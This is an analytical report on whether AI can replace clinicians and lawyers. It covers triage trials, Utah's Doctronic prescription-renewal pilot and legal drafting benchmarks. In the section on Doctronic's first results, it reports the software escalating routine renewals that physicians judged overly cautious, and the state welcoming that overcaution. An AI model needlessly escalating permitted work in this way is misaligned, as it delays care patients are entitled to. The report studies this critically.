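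A trial of assistance can therefore give similar results whether the model is better or worse than the clinicians. Suppose clinicians make errors with 10% of patients and adopt the model's plan for one patient in five, regardless of whether it is right. If the model alone would make errors with 5% of patients, the assisted error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%. If it would make errors with 15%, the assisted rate is 11%. Replacing the clinicians with the first model would halve errors, and replacing them with the second would increase errors by half, but a trial of assistance would have to distinguish 9% from 11% to show which model was better.

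The safety results are no better a guide to how safe the model would be without a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm that they could attribute to the model, but their expert panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Without a clinician, nobody could have rejected that advice. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so it could not test the most important decision in triage, which is identifying those patients.

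The claim's fourth premise adds another difficulty because it compares the machine with the care people can actually get. Every patient in the Kenyan and Nigerian trials had a clinician, so the closest comparison for someone with nobody else to ask is the Oxford control group, which used search engines and NHS web pages. The chatbots of 2024 did no better than that group.

A direct test would assign callers at random to a nurse or to software, then follow both groups to see who needed urgent care but was not sent for it. Such a trial would have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to measure deaths and hospital admissions, but simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

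## Medical systems already in use

In January 2026, Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State officials described the program as the first of its kind to win state approval, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*.

Renewing a prescription is not triage, but it involves a similar decision about whether the patient can continue as before or needs to see a clinician first. It is also an unusually favorable case for replacing professional judgment with software, because a doctor has already done most of the difficult work by making the diagnosis and choosing the drug.

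### From the request to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, for a term of 12 months. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the software for practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

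A request goes through these steps:

1. The software discloses that it is generative AI and explains how to complain to the state. The patient opens an account, and an outside company checks the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and turns the patient away if it cannot match them.
3. It searches Surescripts, an American network for electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. If it finds a prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a provider licensed in Utah.
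4. It asks what the drug is for, how the patient takes it, whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that the drug requires.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. After a set number of renewals, which varies by drug, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

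The second and third steps rely on documents rather than a patient's memory, but the fourth relies mostly on what the patient reports. Breda and colleagues' experiment with SymptomAI suggests that asking direct questions helps, but a patient who wrongly believes that last year's kidney test was normal will pass that mistake on to the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to patients' health records.

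The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191 and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* gives 190. The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heart rhythms) and a headache remedy containing butalbital, which probably explains the lower counts. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs and medicines for attention deficit disorder.

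Most of the drugs treat common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the list also includes vitamin E and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing a blood thinner by mistake can lead to a serious bleed, whereas a mistaken vitamin renewal does little harm. A single error rate for all 192 drugs would therefore give little information about how often the more dangerous mistakes occur.

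### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' role as the number of patients grows. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians still review every decision, but afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The software assists the physician only in the first phase. In the second, the patient may already be taking the tablets when the physician reads the case, so the software has replaced the physician's judgment even though a physician checks all of its work. A late check can still catch a mistake before it does much harm, particularly with drugs whose side effects develop slowly.

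The agreement lists the measures the state would review before each change, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for them. It originally counted all patients together, so if most of the first 250 had wanted blood-pressure tablets, the software could have begun renewing blood thinners unsupervised after physicians had checked only a few such cases.

The state later closed that gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the revised rules, under which each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the new groups match the nine classes in the original list, the first phase will take at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250, and the less common classes may stay in it for a long time.

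### The first five months of results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when the patient needed new laboratory tests. A physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician supported renewal 97% of the time.

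The table converts these percentages into numbers for 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

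The real number of cases was probably much smaller than 1,000. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small but gave no figure. Seven months into the partnership, it reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

The review procedure inflated the 97% approval rate. A second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. In 6% of cases, the first physician hesitated and the second approved. If the two were equally strict and both had reviewed every case, the second would probably have hesitated in about another 6% that the first approved. Both physicians would then have approved only about 85% of the recommended renewals.

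Some of that disagreement comes from differences between the physicians and has little to do with the software. On the same assumption, two reviewers would agree with each other in about 88% of cases, slightly less often than the first reviewer agreed with the software. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a summary for the medical board, similarly reports that clinicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is a respectable result for the software and another sign that even routine cases often have no single right answer.

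However, agreement is a limited measure of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal using the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the software failed to elicit it, the physician would have seen no problem in the record and approved the renewal too. To measure this kind of error, a physician would have to interview the same patients independently, as the clinic doctors did in the Nigerian trial. Agreement also doesn't show whether patients stayed well, or whether they took their medicine more regularly, which is the benefit Doctronic promised.

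About three months into the pilot, the state had limited evidence on harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in every case where its software and the physicians disagreed. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only reports of advantages such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

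Those signs are reassuring, but they come from a period when physicians could stop every bad renewal, so they don't show how many incidents would have occurred without the physicians. The 250 reviewed patients are also too few to prove much about rare harms.

Doctronic chose renewals because they are routine, but its software still passed more than a quarter of them to a person. The physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Even if Doctronic removed every needless escalation and nothing else changed, about 19% of requests would still need a physician.

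By a rough calculation, physicians in the third phase would see about a third of cases. Of 1,000 requests, they would handle the 280 escalations and check 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals. If the software performed as it did in the first five months, a physician would have wanted more information for roughly 65 of the 720 renewals, and random checks would catch between three and seven of those. Sampling on that scale can reveal that a system is getting worse, but it is unlikely to catch any particular patient's mistaken renewal.

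### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is more than a clerical task, because a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this review, they said, a patient may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

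The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials wrote that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the software had to ask about most of what the board had listed. They also said the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

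The state has the better argument against suspending the first phase, when the system could not yet act without a physician. But its reply does not justify the later phases, which were the point of the pilot. The board's concern about outdated treatment also applies even when the software makes no errors. A system that can only renew or escalate will keep a patient on an adequate drug indefinitely unless the patient's answers trigger an escalation, whereas a doctor might notice that a better drug has become available. The required clinician visits reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

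The board compared the software with a careful doctor, but according to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. If that is right, some patients get a more thorough review from the software than they would from a busy practice. People who cannot reach a doctor may also run out of medicine without it. Neither side offered figures on how carefully Utah's doctors handle renewals, so it is unclear whether the software would raise or lower the standard.

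The dispute has since eased. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office, and the office now brings new proposals to the group before approving them. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards.

### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, which the state presents as proof that a practitioner is accountable for each order. In the later phases, that physician does not have to review the case, so the name does not show whether anyone exercised judgment.

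The physicians' accountability is also limited, because the licensing division promises in the agreement not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic physician who was only the named prescriber on a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. The state nevertheless says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". An injured patient can still sue, but the physician's licence, the usual guarantee of professional care, is at much less risk.

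TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford University, criticised the contract for being unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients. The state now requires companies in the program to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Mello also warned that a company might significantly change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state can only act on problems it notices, though it can require changes or end the agreement at any time.

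### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has already approved pilots for harder tasks. A second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. The state had also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 further proposals.

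In the acne pilot run by Nolla Health, software both diagnoses patients and decides what to prescribe, so its limits are tighter. It may prescribe only mild treatments that go on the skin. Fixed rules block or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the software never misses a blocking rule.

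Doctronic's early results were 91% by the first physician's verdict, which would have failed that 95% test, and 97% by the more generous count, which would have passed. A pass mark therefore means little unless the agreement also specifies who reviews the cases and what happens when reviewers disagree.

Doctronic's status at the end of 2026 is less clear. Its website advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement would eventually permit this, but physicians reviewed every renewal in all the results published so far. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October. The state may extend it, but in its published answers, it describes any extension as a separate decision and does not announce one.

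### Confidence cut-offs

Doctronic's software escalates a case when it detects particular warning signs. A system can instead estimate its confidence in each decision, act alone when that confidence is above a chosen cut-off, and send all other cases to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone. Raising the cut-off usually makes its decisions in those cases more accurate but reduces coverage.

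The table shows how this works for 1,000 invented cases. Clinicians would agree with the system on 99% of the 400 cases in which it is most confident, 95% of the next 300, 90% of the next 200, and 75% of the last 100.

| Cases the system handles alone | Agreement on those cases | Disagreements nobody reviews | Cases for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 99.0% | 4 | 600 |
| 700 | 97.3% | 19 | 300 |
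| 900 | 95.7% | 39 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 64 | 0 |

Each step down the table saves clinicians fewer reviews for each additional disagreement it lets through. Letting the system handle 700 cases instead of 400 saves 300 reviews and lets through 15 more disagreements, or one for every 20 reviews saved. The next step lets through one for every ten reviews saved, and the last step lets through one for every four. A service that would have a clinician read ten cases, but not 20, to catch one disagreement should therefore let the system handle 700 cases. This applies the cost ratio to clinicians' time instead of needless referrals.

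Saenz and colleagues (2026) applied a cut-off of this kind in a study of autonomous primary care. Agreement was 96.3% in the cases above the cut-off and 87.0% in the cases it excluded, so disagreement was about three and a half times as common among the excluded cases. The system's confidence was therefore informative, unlike ChatGPT Health's.

The cut-off would still have missed more than half of the disagreements. If it had excluded a fifth of 1,000 cases, clinicians would have read those 200 and found 26 disagreements, while about 30 would have remained among the 800 cases where the system was confident. An average also doesn't show how serious each disagreement was. A cut-off could remove many disagreements over which cream to use but leave in a confident failure to recognise a heart attack. Researchers found similar confident under-triage in 15 chatbots tested on psychiatric emergencies.

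### Deciding who needs care in the first place

Utah's pilots exclude emergency and acute care, and patients whose condition is unstable, so someone has already done the most important part of triage before the software is used. The same is true of Google's study of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The study tested AMIE with 98 patients at a clinic in Boston and admitted only people whom staff had already judged not to need emergency care, the restriction that Sivanathan and colleagues criticised. It therefore could not show whether AMIE would have recognised the patients whom staff turned away. The study was also small, and even a perfect safety record with 98 patients would be compatible with a serious error in about 3% of cases.

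England's online version of NHS Pathways accepts patients before anyone has triaged them, but it follows a fixed algorithm, so its record does not show how well a language model that chooses its own questions would perform. The British government wants to make the NHS App the main way into the health service by 2028, with AI to advise people on non-urgent problems and direct them to the right service. The app would then have to determine which problems are non-urgent. In Boston, staff made that decision in advance, and Utah's regulators have so far kept it out of their pilots.

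## Tests of legal drafting

A test of drafting can examine exactly what the client would receive, because a reviewer can read the whole contract before anyone signs it. As with medical vignettes, though, whoever sets the task has already found out what happened and what the client wants.

### Contracts drafted by lawyers and by software

The test closest to routine work is *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, published in September 2025 by LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group of lawyers and AI specialists. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, the group gave 30 tasks from practising lawyers to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. Some tasks were standard drafting, either writing a standard clause or adapting an existing contract to new facts. Others required a custom clause for an unusual deal.

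A draft counted as reliable if it followed the instructions, got the material facts right, and used the correct legal principles and terms. HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* describes the grading. Two language models judged each draft. When their judgments differed, legal experts read both models' reasons and decided. The experts also spot-checked other drafts. The last row of the table, for lawyers who used AI tools, comes from Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers*.

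| Who wrote the draft | Reliable first drafts |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, on average | 56.7% |
| Best lawyer | 70% |
| AI tools, on average | 57% |
| Best AI tool (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.3% |
| Lawyers using AI tools | 61.5% |

The two averages are practically equal. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 22 reliable drafts on 30 tasks (73.3%), and one more failure would have put it level with the best lawyer. Luck alone could produce a range about as wide as the one between the tools' lowest and highest scores, 44% and 73.3%. If each of the 13 tools had a 57% chance of success on every task, the best would typically score about 72% and the worst about 42%. (Luck would matter less if some tasks were too hard for every tool and others were easy for all of them.) The study is reasonable evidence that the tools as a group drafted about as reliably as the lawyers, but poor evidence that any one tool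 was better than the rest.

The lawyers' own score is more surprising, since experienced people produced an unreliable first draft 43% of the time. They spent just under 13 minutes on each task, and in practice a lawyer would reread the draft or show it to a colleague. Still, comparisons of software with lawyers should not assume that lawyers get everything right the first time.

Lawyers and software made different mistakes. One task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and some emails with a screenshot containing one party's details. The human lawyer extracted those details completely, but every AI draft contained incomplete or inaccurate company information. In another task, which called for a 10% penalty clause, all the tools wrote 10% but one lawyer wrote "9%". Either kind of mistake could undermine the claim for the unpaid £1,000 invoice, which needs the right debtor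 and the right rate of interest. A missing company detail is easy to notice if the software leaves a blank, but much harder to notice if it fills the gap with something plausible.

The tools warned of legal risks more often than the lawyers did. In tasks where a clause might be unenforceable or break a rule, explicit warnings appeared in 83% of drafts from tools built for lawyers, 55% of drafts from general-purpose tools, and none of the lawyers' drafts. One of these tasks requested a penalty clause that might not have been enforceable under New York law. This is important evidence for the claim, because noticing such problems is a part of drafting that seems to need a lawyer. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, though, since a lawyer might have raised the problem in conversation instead of in the draft.

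Seven of the 13 tools came from legal-technology companies, and some companies withdrew or asked not to be named. If those with poor results were more likely to withdraw, the published average for the tools is too high. HumanSignal, which describes the grading favourably, sells the platform that the graders used. But the main findings do not favour the legal-technology companies, as general-purpose tools were slightly more reliable than specialised ones.

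### Law students with and without AI

Two randomised trials measured how much using a model helps people draft. The first, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), took place in the summer of 2023. After several hours of training, 60 law students at the University of Minnesota completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, doing each task either with or without GPT-4. The researchers graded the results without knowing who had used the model.

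| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint, which starts a lawsuit | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| A contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| A section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| A memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 made the students faster on every task but hardly improved the quality of their work. It helped most with the contract and least with the memo, which required advice on a particular client's problem. On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, the weaker students improved the most. One would expect this if the model could produce a competent draft but not an excellent one.

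The second trial used newer tools and found clear gains in quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 127 law students to work with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. o1-preview reasons step by step before it answers. Vincent AI searches a collection of legal sources and gives the passages it finds to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

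Both o1-preview and Vincent AI significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks by a statistically significant 50% to 130%. If quality had stayed the same, gains of that size would cut an hour's work to between 26 and 40 minutes. The tools did particularly well at drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, and those who used Vincent AI produced no more hallucinations than those who worked without AI. The researchers suggest combining the two tools' approaches, which many later products have done.

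Both trials tested people using AI, as the clinic trials in Kenya and Nigeria did, so they don't show how good the tools' drafts would have been without a person to correct them. The participants were students, and the first trial gives some reason to expect smaller quality gains among experienced lawyers. Another Minnesota trial, in 2026, examined how AI affected students' own reasoning.

### A benchmark of large-firm work

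Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a much harder test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 grading criteria. Each task imitates a partner at a large firm handing work to a junior lawyer. The model receives an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant. It then works as an agent, opening files and running searches to produce a document for the partner to review.

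In one task, a client is buying a fictional software company for $458 million. The partner wants a report on the company's change-of-control provisions, contract terms that take effect when a business gets a new owner. The folder contains eight important contracts among other papers, and the task's designers planted nine legal issues in them. One is a licence that stops being exclusive after the sale. The grading list has 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue. They include whether the report states the facts correctly, rates how serious the problem is, estimates the money at stake and recommends what to do.

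Harvey's main score is the all-pass rate, which is the share of tasks with every criterion met, rather than the criterion pass rate, which is the share of individual criteria met. Grupen and colleagues defend this strict standard by arguing that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or force the client to redo the analysis.

This is very different from drafting a debt claim or an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A model that fails to complete the report might still draft a simple document well, so low scores on Harvey's benchmark are only weak evidence against using software for standard drafting. The benchmark is more useful for studying how small errors add up in a document that nobody corrects.

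### From single errors to whole documents

Dividing 75,000 criteria among roughly 1,200 tasks gives about 62 per task. Suppose that a model has a 94% chance of meeting each criterion and that its errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another no more likely. The chance that it meets all 62 is then

0.94⁶² ≈ 0.022, or about 2%.

In July 2026, Harvey (2026) reported an all-pass rate of 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, more than five times that figure. Two testing companies also run the benchmark and publish both scores for each model. The next table uses results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the last of which covers an earlier version. The third column repeats the calculation for each model's criterion pass rate.

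| Model and tester | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate if errors were independent | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI | 96.3% | 9.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Vals AI | 94.6% | 3.2% | 16.3% |
| Astra for Law 6.2, Artificial Analysis | 94.4% | 2.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (July version) | 93.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |

Every model produced far more error-free documents than it would have if its errors were independent, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the documents.

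The design of the criteria explains part of this. A model that overlooks the exclusive licence fails every criterion about that licence. If models only missed whole issues, a model that found 94% of the issues would complete 0.94⁹ ≈ 57% of tasks with nine issues. The actual scores fall between this figure and the one expected if models missed each criterion independently, which suggests that models also find issues but get single details wrong.

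Differences in the number of criteria per task probably explain some of the rest. Harvey puts the average at about 50, with hundreds in the largest tasks. Tasks with fewer criteria are much easier to complete perfectly. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 104, the average would still be 62, but a model with independent errors and a 94% criterion pass rate would meet every criterion on about 15% of the tasks. Errors may therefore cluster within documents less than the table suggests.

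When errors cluster, more documents are entirely free of them, but a client benefits only if the service can identify those documents without having a lawyer read them all. This is the claim's third premise, and neither score measures it.

Mistakes in grading also have a large effect. Language models do the grading, and if they wrongly failed 1% of the criteria, a flawless document with 62 criteria would pass only 54% of the time. The criteria can be wrong too. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no document could have met from the testers' private set of 120 tasks. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Faulty criteria therefore caused some of the failures in earlier results.

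### The latest scores

Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run the test differently, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Vals AI follows Harvey's method closely. Two language models grade each document, and the final score is the average of their all-pass rates. Artificial Analysis gives the models being tested different software tools and uses three graders. Since its latest revision, it has also given no credit to a document with a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

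On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking with 27.1%, followed by Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open with 25.0% each. The test has only 120 tasks, so these scores have a standard error of about four percentage points, and the order of the leaders could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 20.8%. The table shows four models that both companies tested.

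| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | All-pass rate, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinated, and its two scores are similar. The other three hallucinated more and scored at least ten points lower with Artificial Analysis. The penalty for hallucinations probably explains much of the drop, though the different tools and graders must matter too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher with Artificial Analysis (7.2% against 5.0%) despite averaging 0.75 material hallucinations per task.

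Another of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the criteria in the Artificial Analysis test, more than any of the models ranked above it, but it also produced 1.68 material hallucinations per task. The criteria mostly list what a document should contain, so a model can meet nearly all of them and still add something false. A lawyer who reviews the draft may catch the error, though lawyers have already filed court documents that cite cases a model made up. If no lawyer reviews it, the error goes to the client or the court.

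Scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 8.6% in Artificial Analysis's tests, and its successor scored 15.0% two months later. In Vals AI's tests, the same two models scored 7.1% and 16.3%. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's own tests from May, in which the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 7.1% at about $51 per task. Muse Ember scored 25.0% in Vals AI's tests at 12 cents per task. The versions differ, but not nearly enough to explain such a large gap in cost.

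In Harvey's first tests, agents that checked their draft and then changed it had all-pass rates about 1.5 percentage points above average, while those that never reviewed their draft were 1.2 points below. These differences are sizeable given that the best model scored only 7.1%. Revision may improve results, but these are correlations, and the models that revised their work may have been better in other ways.

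### Contracts for in-house lawyers

In June, Harvey added 500 tasks to its Legal Agent Bench that are closer to standard drafting. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes in-house lawyers' work on documents ranging from five-page confidentiality agreements to hundred-page credit agreements. A task may require a first draft, a reply to the other side's changes, or a memo referring an unusual term to someone more senior.

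In one task, an agent acts for a company negotiating a services agreement that has already gone back and forth several times. The other side has returned it with new demands, including an early termination fee and a different governing law. The agent has the earlier drafts, emails that record what each side conceded, and a playbook of positions the company normally accepts. It must accept the points the parties now agree on, keep negotiating those within its authority, reject those that are clearly unacceptable, and escalate the rest. It then produces a marked-up contract for the other side and a list of open issues for the company.

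The playbook is a good example of the claim's second premise, since it lists the right responses to the usual demands. The task also tests escalation directly, because an agent fails if it concedes a point it should have referred to a human.

These tasks are still hard for models. Harvey reports that training its own model, Tenet, on legal work raised the all-pass rate on the contract tasks by two percentage points, a 20% increase in tasks completed. Those figures imply a rise from about 10% to about 12%, or one more task out of the 50 that Harvey used for testing. Harvey describes Tenet's result as the best so far on this set, but Tenet still missed at least one criterion on nearly nine out of ten contract tasks.

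That result doesn't apply directly to simple agreements. Tracking which points the parties have settled over several rounds is much harder than filling in names and dates on a standard form, and Harvey has not published separate scores for the five-page agreements. The closest evidence on simple drafting is still the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, but the best tools it tested are now more than a year old.

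### Whether a simple document has to be perfect

All-pass grading suits some documents better than others. The letter of claim for the unpaid invoice might have ten essential points, including the names of both companies, the amount, the date payment became late, the interest rate and the deadline for a reply. An error in any of these could delay or defeat the claim, so all ten need to be right. A helpful heading matters much less, and a grading list that includes it will fail some letters that would have worked.

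The shorter list also makes the standard much easier to meet. A model with a 94% chance of getting each point right would get every point right in 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of ten-point letters, compared with 2% of documents with 62 criteria. To reach 90% of letters, it would need to get each point right about 99% of the time. That may be realistic for easy points such as copying an invoice number, and a hybrid system can use ordinary code to calculate the interest and dates. Errors would then be most likely in the points that depend on reading the contract or on what the client said.

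Other researchers use shorter lists of grading criteria but still find weaknesses. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 850 questions about legal consultations, case analysis and document drafting, with about 15 criteria per question. A language model graded the answers, after the researchers had aligned its judgments with those of human experts. The researchers concluded that no model performed strongly.

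Lawyers would probably not meet Harvey's standard either. The published rankings include only models, so there is no human score for comparison. But a lawyer whose errors were independent would have to meet 98.9% of the criteria to complete half of the tasks that have 62 criteria. The lawyers in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study failed 43% of much smaller tasks, and under all-pass grading a slip such as writing "9%" for "10%" can fail a whole task. Law firms guard against such slips by having a second person read the draft.

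Much therefore depends on whether anyone reads the document before the client uses it. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that models do not need to reach 99.9% to be useful, provided an experienced lawyer supervises them. Many lawyers seem to agree. Of 72 lawyers surveyed for the LegalBenchmarks.ai study, all of whom used AI at work, only 6% required complete accuracy before using a tool, and 55% were comfortable with less than 90%. These attitudes are sensible for people who plan to check the result, but they do not support sending out documents unchecked, because the essential points in those documents have to be right every time or nearly so.

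A better test for simple documents would separate errors that defeat a document's purpose from those that only make it less polished. Artificial Analysis partly does this by distinguishing material hallucinations from minor ones and reporting how often a document misses no more than one or two criteria. But a single missed criterion could mean an untidy table or the wrong company name, so counting missed criteria can't replace judging which ones matter.

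### Law professors and their students' questions

The most favourable result for language models in law comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with 16 American law professors. Professors who teach contract law wrote questions of the kind that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. The professors each answered some of them, and so did two Google AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. NotebookLM could search the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

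In 2,918 comparisons, the AI answers beat the professors' answers about 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of the answers by other professors. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and the best professor did about as well as the AI systems.

Longer answers tended to win, but length and style together explained only part of the AI systems' advantage. The systems also kept their lead on questions with no clear answer, either because no rule covered the point or because a vague standard applied. One might expect from Hart's argument about open texture that they would do worst on such questions. Professors also agreed about which answers were better more often than personal taste would explain, so the systems seem to have learned something about what lawyers regard as good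 reasoning.

Explaining contract law to a student is a different task from drafting a contract. The question is already complete, the answer is short, and nobody signs it or sues over it. The professors also chose between two answers without having to say whether either was reliable, so the preferred answer could still contain a mistake. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors, but that blanket scepticism might be just as unwarranted.

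### Five tasks for lawyers in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experts on longer pieces of real work. The professionals who built its tasks came from 44 occupations, including law, and had an average of 14 years' experience. They based the tasks on their own past work and supplied the document, spreadsheet or presentation that a good professional would produce for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human's version with a model's, without being told which was which.

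Across all occupations, the best model of the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. The results for lawyers alone are much less informative, because the set that experts graded contains only five tasks per occupation. Each model produced three versions of every task and three experts judged each version, so there are 45 comparisons for lawyers, but all from the same five tasks. Similarly, the 64 answers about emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test came from only two scenarios. With five legal tasks, a model that happened to suit two of them would look far better at law than one that didn't.

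The results for all 44 occupations are more informative about routine work. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, which supports the claim, since most standard drafting is short. They did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to about 42% of their original length and left the model to find out where the data was and what format to use. Clients' instructions are often similarly incomplete. For example, a business owner may ask for "a contract for the new supplier" without saying who bears the risk if a delivery is late.

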